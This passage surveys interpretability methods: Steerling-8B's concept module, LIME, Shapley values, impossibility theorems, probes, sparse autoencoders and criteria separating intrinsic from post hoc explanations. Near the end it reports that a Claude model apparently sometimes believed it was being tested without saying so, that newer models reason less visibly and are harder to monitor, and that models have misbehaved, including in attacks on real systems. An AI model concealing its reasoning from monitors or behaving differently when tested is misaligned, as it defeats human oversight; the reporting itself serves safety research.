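Because the residual is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, and the final layer receives the same numbers as it would without the module. Any information in Steerling-8B can therefore reach the answer without passing through a concept, which was impossible in the X-ray model. How readable Steerling-8B is depends on whether, after training, the residual is small and the concepts match their names.

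To achieve this, Guide Labs penalised the model during training for missing a labelled concept. The labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the penalty uses the probability that it is active at least once, which is 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…, where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's scores at the hidden tokens. To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept scores with the true labels, phasing out the replacement towards the end of training. In the later stages it also switched off the residual at random 30% of the time. It limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, which are much easier to inspect than hundreds of thousands of neurons but still far more than the seven items in Rudin's estimate.

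#### How much passes through the concepts

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues added up the sizes of the contributions to each token's score, ignoring their signs. Concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total in the base model and 89.3% in the version trained to follow instructions, and the residual accounted for the rest.

These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, and training pushed the unnamed ones to reproduce whatever the named ones missed. A high total is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts account for most of it. The two groups also overlapped more in the instruction-following version, where the measure of their dependence rose from 1.5 to 2.9.

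Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the company later named unnamed concepts by choosing labels that fit the words each concept makes most likely. Some labels fit well, including those for British spelling, typing errors and broken characters. On a coherence score calculated from the model's internal representations, the unnamed concepts centred on 0.20 to 0.30 and the named ones on 0.35 to 0.45, though the two groups overlapped substantially. Labelling concepts after training is a post hoc explanation, so understanding a good part of this intrinsically interpretable model depends on post hoc work.

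The evidence on whether the model needs its residual is mixed. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, though Guide Labs decided to keep it. Madsen and colleagues also trained a smaller model without a residual from the start, and it did clearly worse. It scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, compared with 0.36 for the same model with a residual and 0.25 for guessing. The two results are compatible, since a network may need the residual while it learns and depend on it less afterwards.

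#### Whether the concepts mean what their names say

Madsen and colleagues ran a human study of the concept names. Nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts, each made up of words that occur unusually often in passages with that concept. They rated how clearly each list pointed to a single idea, and 55% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, while 17% were 1 or 2. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names by other participants averaged 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less.

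The names are therefore good descriptions of the word lists. But the lists came from the labelled training text, so the study did not test whether the trained model uses a concept the way its name suggests, and leakage would not have affected the ratings. No one tried to use the concepts to predict or correct the model's behaviour.

Steering tests more directly whether a concept is named accurately. If it is, adding more of the concept to the hidden state should make the text more about that subject. On a late checkpoint from the first stage of training, this worked only in part. A language model rated the results on scales from 0 to 2, and steering scored 1.07 for the presence of the concept and 0.97 for the quality of the text. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them,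 and Madsen and colleagues concluded that training had not included this kind of intervention. After they added short training phases that did include it, steering scored 1.25 and 1.06.

#### Benchmark scores

Steerling-8B's base model averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about a tenth below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It scores higher than Llama 2 and an early DeepSeek model, but almost 16 points lower than OLMo 2. The instruction-following version compares less well, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of the five models it was compared with.

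Comparing Steerling-8B with its peers does not isolate how much the concept module reduces performance, because the peers also differ in their training data and in how they generate text. To measure the module's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it. They report that the module changes the rate of improvement with extra computation by a small, fixed amount, so the reduction does not grow with scale. The largest plain models in this comparison used about 1/760 of the computation that went into Steerling-8B. In the smallest models, the concept module was much bigger than the network it was attached to, which distorts the fitted trend. The result is encouraging, but applying it to a model of commercial size means extrapolating far beyond the models tested.

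### The claimed trade-off with accuracy

Many researchers assume that readable models must be less accurate, and Rudin traces part of this belief to a figure that isn't based on data. The US defence research agency DARPA published the figure when it invited proposals for its explainable AI programme. It shows methods along a smooth curve, with accuracy falling as explainability rises, and neither axis has units. Rudin also asks which algorithms a version based on data would compare, since comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be a poor test of whether readability reduces accuracy.

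Rudin's own counterexample is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by reading the models, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and reprocessing it. In the end, the most accurate predictors were sparse models with meaningful features. A comparison on a fixed dataset would have missed this benefit because it leaves out the stage where people learn from the model.

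There is also a theoretical reason to expect that models can be both accurate and readable. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same data. If the set is large and varied, it may well contain a simple model. Madsen and colleagues cite Semenova and colleagues (2022), who found that these sets are large in practice and that models with quite different structures can perform equally well. In the lender's case, the four-leaf tree and the formula with an interaction term both belong to the set.

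According to this argument, a simple model probably exists, but this is not guaranteed. A large set of accurate neural networks may contain only ones that nobody can read. Even if a readable model exists, Rudin accepts that finding it takes more computation and more knowledge of the subject than training a black box. Many organisations have no analysts who can do this work.

Madsen and colleagues instead conclude from the Rashomon set that if many models predict equally well by different means, an explanation of one describes whichever model training happened to produce. Another run on the same data might give a feature the opposite effect. Fixing the list of concepts in advance at least means that the model from every run is explained in terms of the same concepts, although two models may still use those concepts differently.

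Rudin limits the claim of equal accuracy mainly to structured data with meaningful features, where the case for it is strong. After working on many high-stakes decisions in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, Rudin had not yet found one that required a complete black box. For images, Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains and argues more cautiously that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Language seems harder still. Steerling-8B, which has a residual and thousands of unnamed concepts, performs fairly close to its peers, but the small model that had to do without a residual lost accuracy. How much accuracy a model loses seems to depend on how strict the constraint is and on whether the data already come in units that people understand.

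### Whether people benefit from a readable model

A main reason to want a readable model is to catch its mistakes. Rudin describes a network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the medical content. Rudin argues that this could not have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested a version of this idea. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a weighted-sum model. Some saw a model with two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights, and the other half saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and, after rounding,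 the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of 12 new apartments, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so by this measure the small, clear model was easier to understand.

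Understanding the model did not lead people to use it better. On ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy its predictions. Participants given the clear two-feature model departed from its predictions as much as those given the eight-feature black box did, although they reported slightly more confidence in the clear model.

The last two apartments tested whether people could spot a model's mistake. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom and did not adjust for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so they overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, both groups stayed about equally close to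 the prediction, but those who saw the weights made larger errors in estimating the actual price. People with no model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than people with one.

A second experiment with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth gave much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the least able to guess the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, their own price estimates were also the furthest from the model's predictions and had the largest errors.

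The kind of mistake may be part of the reason. The model lacked an interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms, much like the lender's weighted sum without its extra term. The weights show people what the model includes, but people still have to notice what it leaves out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and their last two experiments support this. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with clear models corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note about an apartment's unusual layout, and the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared for them.

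The participants were members of the public who spent a short time on an online task, and only two apartments tested their ability to catch errors. A specialist who studies a model for weeks, as Rudin's team did with the power grid, is much better placed to find its faults. The experiments are closer to the work of a loan officer or a judge who sees one case after another with a score attached. A warning that the case was unusual helped participants, and a black box could come with the same warning.

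## How explanations are produced after training, and how they fail

Nobody has built a readable alternative to most large models, so anyone who wants to understand these models has to study them after training. Some methods examine only how a model's outputs change with its inputs. Others examine the numbers the model computes while producing an output.

### Local surrogates

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a black box, so that people can read the imitation instead. The best-known way to build one for a single prediction is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It has four steps:

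1. Perturb: make many altered copies of the input.
2. Query: run the black box on each copy and record its prediction.
3. Weight: give copies that resemble the original more weight than copies that differ from it a lot.
4. Fit: find the simple model, usually a weighted sum, that best matches the recorded predictions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

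Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + λ × complexity(g)

Here f is the black box, z is each copy of the input in turn, π(z) is its weight, and λ is a penalty like the one for extra leaves in a tree. To test LIME in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) made 100 copies of each input by adding random noise to its features.

Suppose the lender's applicant with low income and low debt wants an explanation and cannot see the table. The only possible copies are the four groups. If the applicant's own group has a weight of 1, and each changed feature halves the weight, the best-fitting weighted sum is

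probability ≈ 0.47 + 0.50 × income − 0.30 × debt

In the original model, high income would add 0.40 for this applicant and high debt would subtract 0.40. The surrogate makes income look much more important than debt because applicants with both high income and high debt, for whom debt matters less, also influence its fit. Rudin argues that an imitation must be wrong for some inputs, and this one is slightly wrong for all four groups.

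The result also depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance.

| Weight multiplied, for each changed feature, by | Coefficient of income | Coefficient of debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all copies count equally) | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | −0.37 |

Nothing in the lender's model determines which row to use. The narrowest neighbourhood comes closest to the true effects here, but in a model with continuous features it would describe only very small changes. An applicant considering paying off a large debt needs to know the effect of a large change, which a narrow surrogate may get badly wrong.

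### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way of dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee applied them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP, with features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

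The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and d is the total number of features. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the data. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature i becomes known. Weighting by the first bracket averages these changes over all the orders in which someone could learn the features. With two features, each order counts for half.

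For the applicant with low income and low debt, the average predictions are:

| Known about the applicant | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.575 |
| Low income | 0.30 |
| Low debt | 0.70 |
| Low income and low debt | 0.50 |

Learning about the income first lowers the average by 0.275. Learning about it after the debt lowers the average by 0.20. The Shapley value of income is the mean of the two, −0.2375. For debt the two changes are +0.125 and +0.20, which gives +0.1625. Together with the baseline, the values add up to the prediction:

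0.575 − 0.2375 + 0.1625 = 0.50

So low income counted against the applicant and low debt counted in their favour. That is correct, but it doesn't show the applicant the interaction between the two, which is that debt matters more at low incomes. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, showed that Shapley values divide every interaction equally among the features involved. Here the interaction is worth +0.075, the amount by which the closest additive model fell short for this group, and each feature's value includes half of it.

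Because of this, very different models can produce the same explanation. If the lender's four probabilities were 0.50, 0, 0.80 and 1.00, in the order of the original table, this applicant would get the same baseline and Shapley values. Yet in that model, high debt would help applicants with high incomes. A feature involved in several interactions can even have a Shapley value of zero if they cancel out.

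Bordt and von Luxburg address this by reporting interactions separately. Their *n*-Shapley values include a term for every group of up to n features. With n = 2, the applicant's explanation becomes −0.275 for income, +0.125 for debt and +0.075 for the combination. They also proved that *n*-Shapley values exactly recover the component functions of an additive model whose interactions involve at most n features. Ordinary Shapley values therefore recover an additive model with no interactions, however curved its functions are. The proof requires either that the features are statistically independent or that v(S) fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones. When Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model and ran the standard SHAP software on it, the values for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

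This is a success for post hoc explanation, although it mostly covers models that people could read anyway. Other models may need far more terms. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict incomes, and it relied on very high-order interactions. The full calculation also needs an average prediction for every possible set of features, which is 1,024 averages for ten features. In a simulation, three-way interactions could be estimated precisely, but a seven-way interaction would have needed a prohibitive number of samples. Bordt and von Luxburg do not claim that Shapley values suit every model.

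### Inputs that never occur

LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs. To average out an applicant's age, SHAP may combine one person's thirty-year credit history with another person's age of 19. No such applicant appeared in the training data, so the model's prediction may be close to arbitrary, but it still counts towards the explanation. A dishonest lender could exploit this by training a model to recognise artificial inputs and treat only those fairly. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) cites earlier work showing that LIME and SHAP can be deliberately manipulated.

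SHAP can avoid unrealistic combinations by averaging only over real cases that share the known features. But this can give credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have low income and high debt, and the other half have high income and low debt. The lender's model uses only income, and predicts 0.30 for the first half and 0.80 for the second. Anyone who knows an applicant's debt can work out their income, so for a low-income applicant, SHAP gives income and debt a value of −0.125 each. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two papers that found this problem in the conditional version of SHAP.

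A developer can sometimes avoid the choice by training the model to handle missing inputs. Steerling-8B learned to fill in hidden tokens, so a hidden token is an ordinary input for it. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs use this to measure how much each input token matters. But they had to plan for it before training, so the method does not help someone with a finished model that expects complete inputs.

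### Methods that disagree

People often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used these methods in their daily work. Of the 25, 22 nearly always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. One described a loan refusal where two methods disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

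Some differences are harmless because the methods measure different things. In the lender's case, LIME's coefficient for debt is negative because high debt would lower the probability, while the Shapley value is positive because this applicant's low debt raised it. The data scientists seemed aware of this, and 24 of the 25 thought the raw numbers were not comparable. But they expected the methods to identify the same top features, rank them the same way and give the same direction for each feature's effect on the prediction.

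Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If two methods each name five features and three are the same, their agreement is 0.6. The researchers tested six explanation methods on four datasets and eight predictive models, and found that the methods often disagreed, on both tabular and other data.

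The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. The survey is small, but the interviews suggest the problem is common, and someone who chooses by habit may well choose the wrong explanation.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it, with developers controlling how much disagreement remains. This would make the explanations easier to use. However, two methods can agree and both be wrong, and only someone who can retrain the model can use the proposal.

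### The impossibility theorems

When explanations disagree, at least one is unsuitable for the question a person has in mind. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a stronger result about a group of methods that includes SHAP. They considered a user who wants to know how changing one feature would change a prediction, for example whether paying off some debt would help.

Their result applies to methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's value depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the actual input.

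In a model with only one feature, the amount of debt, completeness makes the Shapley value equal to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. If the two predictions are equal, the value is zero. But at that point the prediction could be rising, falling or flat as debt increases, so the value doesn't show what a change in debt would do.

For the general theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who must choose between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near an input, such as "the prediction rises with this feature" and "it falls". Specificity is the chance that the user accepts the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user accepts the second when that is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the description. If the user relies only on values from a complete and linear method, then

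specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1. The explanation therefore guarantees no improvement on guessing.

The proof works by changing the model far from the input. A flexible model can behave in any chosen way near the input and still have almost any average prediction, because the average also depends on distant cases. So for any local behaviour and any attribution, there is a model that has both.

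The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for features with more than a few distinct values. It also assumes that the data used to compute the average include cases outside the neighbourhood of interest. Most importantly, the family of models must be flexible enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The theorem also does not apply to the lender's table, because each feature there has only two values.

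To check whether these worst cases arise in ordinary training, Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They asked whether the methods could identify which way to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. To find the true answers, they changed the feature by up to a tenth of its range and reran the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change, sometimes did much better on tables. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

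The experiments used small or standard networks, so they do not establish how often the methods fail on other models. But they are evidence that the theorem matters in practice. Researchers had already drawn the kind of conclusion the theorem undermines. In one study of cancer trials, they took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

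Shapley values can recover an additive model exactly, but one applicant's values do not show which way the prediction will move if a feature changes. In an additive model, an applicant's Shapley value for a feature gives the height of that feature's curve at one point. Values for hundreds of applicants trace out the whole curve, so a reader can see its slope. The reader also has to know that the model has no interactions, which a single explanation cannot establish.

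Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and querying the model directly. The lender can find out whether low debt would have changed a decision by changing the debt and running the model again. More general questions take more queries. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which the model is sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms. Querying is slow and requires access to the model, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

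### Probes

Researchers with access to a network's internals can test what information a given layer holds, usually with a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from the layer's activations. To look for information about age in a lender's network, they would run the network on applicants whose ages they know, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum of those activations to predict age. If the probe is accurate on new applicants, the layer contains information about age.

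A probe can find information that the network does not use, as Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs point out. They do not test this, but it follows from how probes work. If age is one of the inputs, a probe on the input layer will always find it, even when every weight on age is zero. Later layers can also carry information that no subsequent layer uses, such as the car feature that Cammarata traced into InceptionV1's dog neurons.

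The standard way to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds is to change the activations so that the probe's answer changes, and then let the network finish its computation. If the lender's network now predicts a different probability of repayment, those activations affect the decision. If the prediction stays the same, the network probably doesn't use the information the probe found, though it may have a second copy elsewhere. An intervention can also push the activations into a state that no real input would produce, so the problem with artificial inputs recurs inside the network.

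### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only test for a property that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features from the activations without labels, and people then work out what each feature represents. Some researchers build on these tools to make a replacement model for parts of the original network.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual design. An encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which most of the numbers are zero. A decoder then adds up a fixed direction for each non-zero number to produce an approximation x̂. Training minimises

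‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the numbers in z)

The first part penalises errors in the approximation, and the second penalises using too many features at once. Newer designs often limit the number of active features instead. To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages in which it is most active and looks for what they have in common.

This procedure depends on the assumption that an accurate approximation built from few features will use the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this assumption on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, formed by summing about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They trained four leading designs and gave each the correct number of features.

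When all features were equally common, three of the designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the true features; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for each input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

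The team then tested autoencoders on real language models, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions in which an important part stayed at or near its random starting values. They froze the decoder's directions in one version, froze the encoder in another, and let each decoder direction move only a limited distance in the third. If the standard tests measure how well an autoencoder has learned the network's features, these versions should do much worse.

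| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying because editing facts is itself a causal intervention. An edit can succeed even when the features behind it are partly random, so a successful intervention does not prove that researchers have found the network's own components.

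The comparison is limited because the partly random versions still learned a good deal, since training adjusted everything that was not fixed. In the version with limited movement, a direction could turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves room for real learning. The artificial data also relied on the assumption of superposition, which recent work on neurons has questioned. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. This conclusion is well supported, but it does not mean that autoencoders never find them.

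### Explanations as hypotheses

Many of these failures matter less if people treat an explanation as a guess to check. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives drug discovery as an example. A post hoc method can suggest which parts of a genetic sequence produce a protein, and a laboratory experiment can then test this. A wrong explanation wastes some time, but nobody has to rely on it.

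The same approach works for models that sort job applications. If an explanation marks the word "woman" in "member of woman's chess club" as important, an auditor can remove the word from many applications and see whether the recommendations change. The explanation is useful because it suggests a test nobody had planned. The paper also describes a hospital that accepted only candidates with programming experience for jobs that involved typing patient data into a computer. A fairness audit by sex or race would have missed this, but the problem is easy to measure once someone suspects it.

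Testing an explanation with a second method doesn't help much when people lack the access or time to do it. A refused applicant cannot run experiments on the lender's model, and a judge with a risk score has to decide that day. Testing can also miss omissions, because if an explanation leaves out an important feature, nobody may think to test it.

Anthropic has used a similar approach on its own models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a list of activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful or readable descriptions. Korznikov's results are a reason for caution, since good reconstruction did not guarantee that sparse autoencoders had found the right features.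 Still, the descriptions became more informative during training. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers then checked these cases with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

Large laboratories have also narrowed the questions they ask. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and six colleagues, it would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress by experiment. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model detects that it is being tested, where adding a direction to the activations had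 worked better than more complex methods.

Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The interpretability team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into readable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems.

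Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on them for its deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

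## The criteria used to tell intrinsic from post hoc

Almost everyone in the field calls a short decision tree intrinsically interpretable and LIME a post hoc method. There is much less agreement about cases in between, such as a tree with thousands of leaves or the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers draw the line with at least five different tests, often without saying which one they are using:

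- Timing: does the explanation take an extra step after training?
- Form: is the model simple enough for a person to follow?
- Separateness: is the explanation a second model?
- Causal position: does the readable part lie on the path from the input to the output?
- Guarantee: did training make the explanation valid?

### Timing and separateness

"Post hoc" is Latin for "after this", and the simplest criterion is when the explanation is produced. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of interpretability in language processing, calls a method post hoc if it produces the explanation after the prediction, and intrinsic if the explanation arises during the prediction and the model relies on it. Others, including Molnar, call a method post hoc if it is applied after training. The two versions classify most methods the same way if the test is whether the explanation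 requires any work beyond training and running the model. The coefficients of a weighted sum require none because training has already fixed them, while LIME has to alter copies of the input and fit a new model to the results.

Rudin mainly objects to such methods because the explanation is a second model, which can differ from the first. Building on this, Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, distinguish endogenous from exogenous explanations. Endogenous explanations come directly from the model and use its own features. Exogenous ones come from a separate model, such as a surrogate, or use a different representation of the data. An endogenous explanation can be true of the model even if a program extracts it long after training. For example, a program could compare two neighbouring leaves of the lender's tree and tell the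 refused applicant that low debt would have been enough for approval. That explanation is post hoc by timing, but it comes directly from the tree rather than from a second model.

### Form and Lipton's levels of transparency

The textbook distinction relies mainly on form. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that a model can be simple in several senses and described three levels of transparency.

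*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The lender's tree passes easily. A balanced tree with 4,096 leaves is too big to take in at once, but each prediction uses only 12 conditions. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction.

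*Decomposability* means that each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. A weighted sum of anonymous or heavily processed features fails this criterion, even if it is short. Weights can also mislead when the features are meaningful. For example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its other features identify the old, the very young and people with weak immune systems.

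*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks.

A model may have to give up one level of transparency to keep another. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to perform as well as a deep network, and so loses decomposability, while the network can work from raw features that people understand. Lipton concluded that a model is not intrinsically interpretable just because it is a linear model, rule list or tree, since a large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Humans have none of the three levels of transparency. They can explain their decisions afterwards, but the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

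### Causal position and guarantee

Nobody can work through billions of parameters by hand, so form is little help in classifying methods that apply to language models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses causal position instead. It calls a method intrinsic if its readable components lie on the critical computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output. The "bone spurs" score in a concept bottleneck meets this criterion because a doctor who corrects it gets a different result, whereas changing a LIME coefficient does nothing to the black box. The paper also counts models in which some information bypasses the concepts as intrinsic, describing them as designs that give up some fidelity for better performance.

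Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs set a stricter test. In their definition, a model is inherently interpretable if its training produces an explanation that meets five conditions:

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone changes one of those variables.
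- Validity: those changes are of a kind that the model's training covered.
- Interpretation: the description of each variable matches what it encodes.
- Coverage: together, the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Agreement has a simple formula. If Δ is the change in the output when someone alters a variable and reruns the model, and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation implies without a rerun, then

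|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the tolerance. The lender's formula with the interaction term meets all five conditions. For a low-income applicant, it implies that high debt will lower the probability by 0.40, and rerunning the model gives exactly that. All four groups appear in the lender's file, "income" and "debt" mean what they say, and nothing else enters the calculation.

The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. A model can satisfy one group and fail the other. Leakage, for example, violates the interpretation condition but can leave agreement intact.

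The definition applies to one kind of question at a time, so a model may meet it for questions about input words but fail it for questions about concepts. Guide Labs calls this a targeted guarantee and does not claim that people can understand the whole model. Whether a model meets the definition also depends on the chosen thresholds. Steerling-8B's base model has 87.6% coverage, so it would meet a threshold of 80% but miss one of 90%.

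### Six cases

The table shows whether each explanation counts as intrinsic under each test.

| Explanation | Timing | Form | Separateness | Causal position | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of a regression with a few features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A path through a tree with thousands of leaves | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention weights, read as the importance of words | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
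| Shapley values of a short tree | No | Yes | Yes, if exact | No | No |
| A probe on a network's activations | No | No | No | No | No |
| A chain of thought | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |

All five tests classify the regression as intrinsic and the probe as post hoc. However, the regression's guarantee holds only for changes that resemble the training data, and it would fail the test of form if it had 400 features. The probe is itself a simple model, used to examine a network that is not simple.

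The large tree fails only the criterion of form. Its conditions determine the prediction, and anyone can check a path through it. That may be enough for someone who wants to understand a single decision, but it will not be enough for someone who has to approve the whole tree before a bank uses it. Guide Labs' definition does not settle this case because it sets no limit on the size of an explanation.

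#### Shapley values of a short tree

Form is a property of the model, while the other four tests concern the explanation. The Shapley values therefore pass the form test only because the tree is short. They require an extra calculation after training, and changing them does not change the tree.

Whether a SHAP explanation is separate from the tree it explains depends on how the software computes the values. An exact calculation only averages the tree's own predictions. Calderon and Reichart, however, group SHAP with LIME as a method that approximates the black box with a simpler surrogate, and by that description the explanation is a second model.

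The Shapley values fail the guarantee test on agreement. For the applicant with low income and low debt, low income has a Shapley value of −0.2375. That suggests the prediction would rise by 0.2375 if the income were unknown, but it rises by only 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.70. A user who tolerates errors of 0.05 could accept this, but the value still doesn't show how a high income would change the prediction.

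#### Attention weights

Attention lets a network combine information from different positions in a text by taking a weighted average of its hidden states at each step. Many researchers have read the weights as showing how important each word was. The network computes these weights as it runs and they affect its output, so they count as intrinsic by the criteria of timing, separateness and causal position. Calderon and Reichart still list attention-based explanations as post hoc, alongside LIME and SHAP. They group these explanations with methods that score the importance of input words, because people usually take each hidden state to represent the word at its position.

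According to Madsen and colleagues in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, the weights show how much each hidden state contributes to the average, but not necessarily how much each word matters, because earlier parts of the network have already mixed the words together. In the sentence "The food was not good", the hidden state at "good" may already include the effect of "not", so a large weight there does not mean that the word "good" mattered most. In Guide Labs' terms, the variable is native but its description is wrong.

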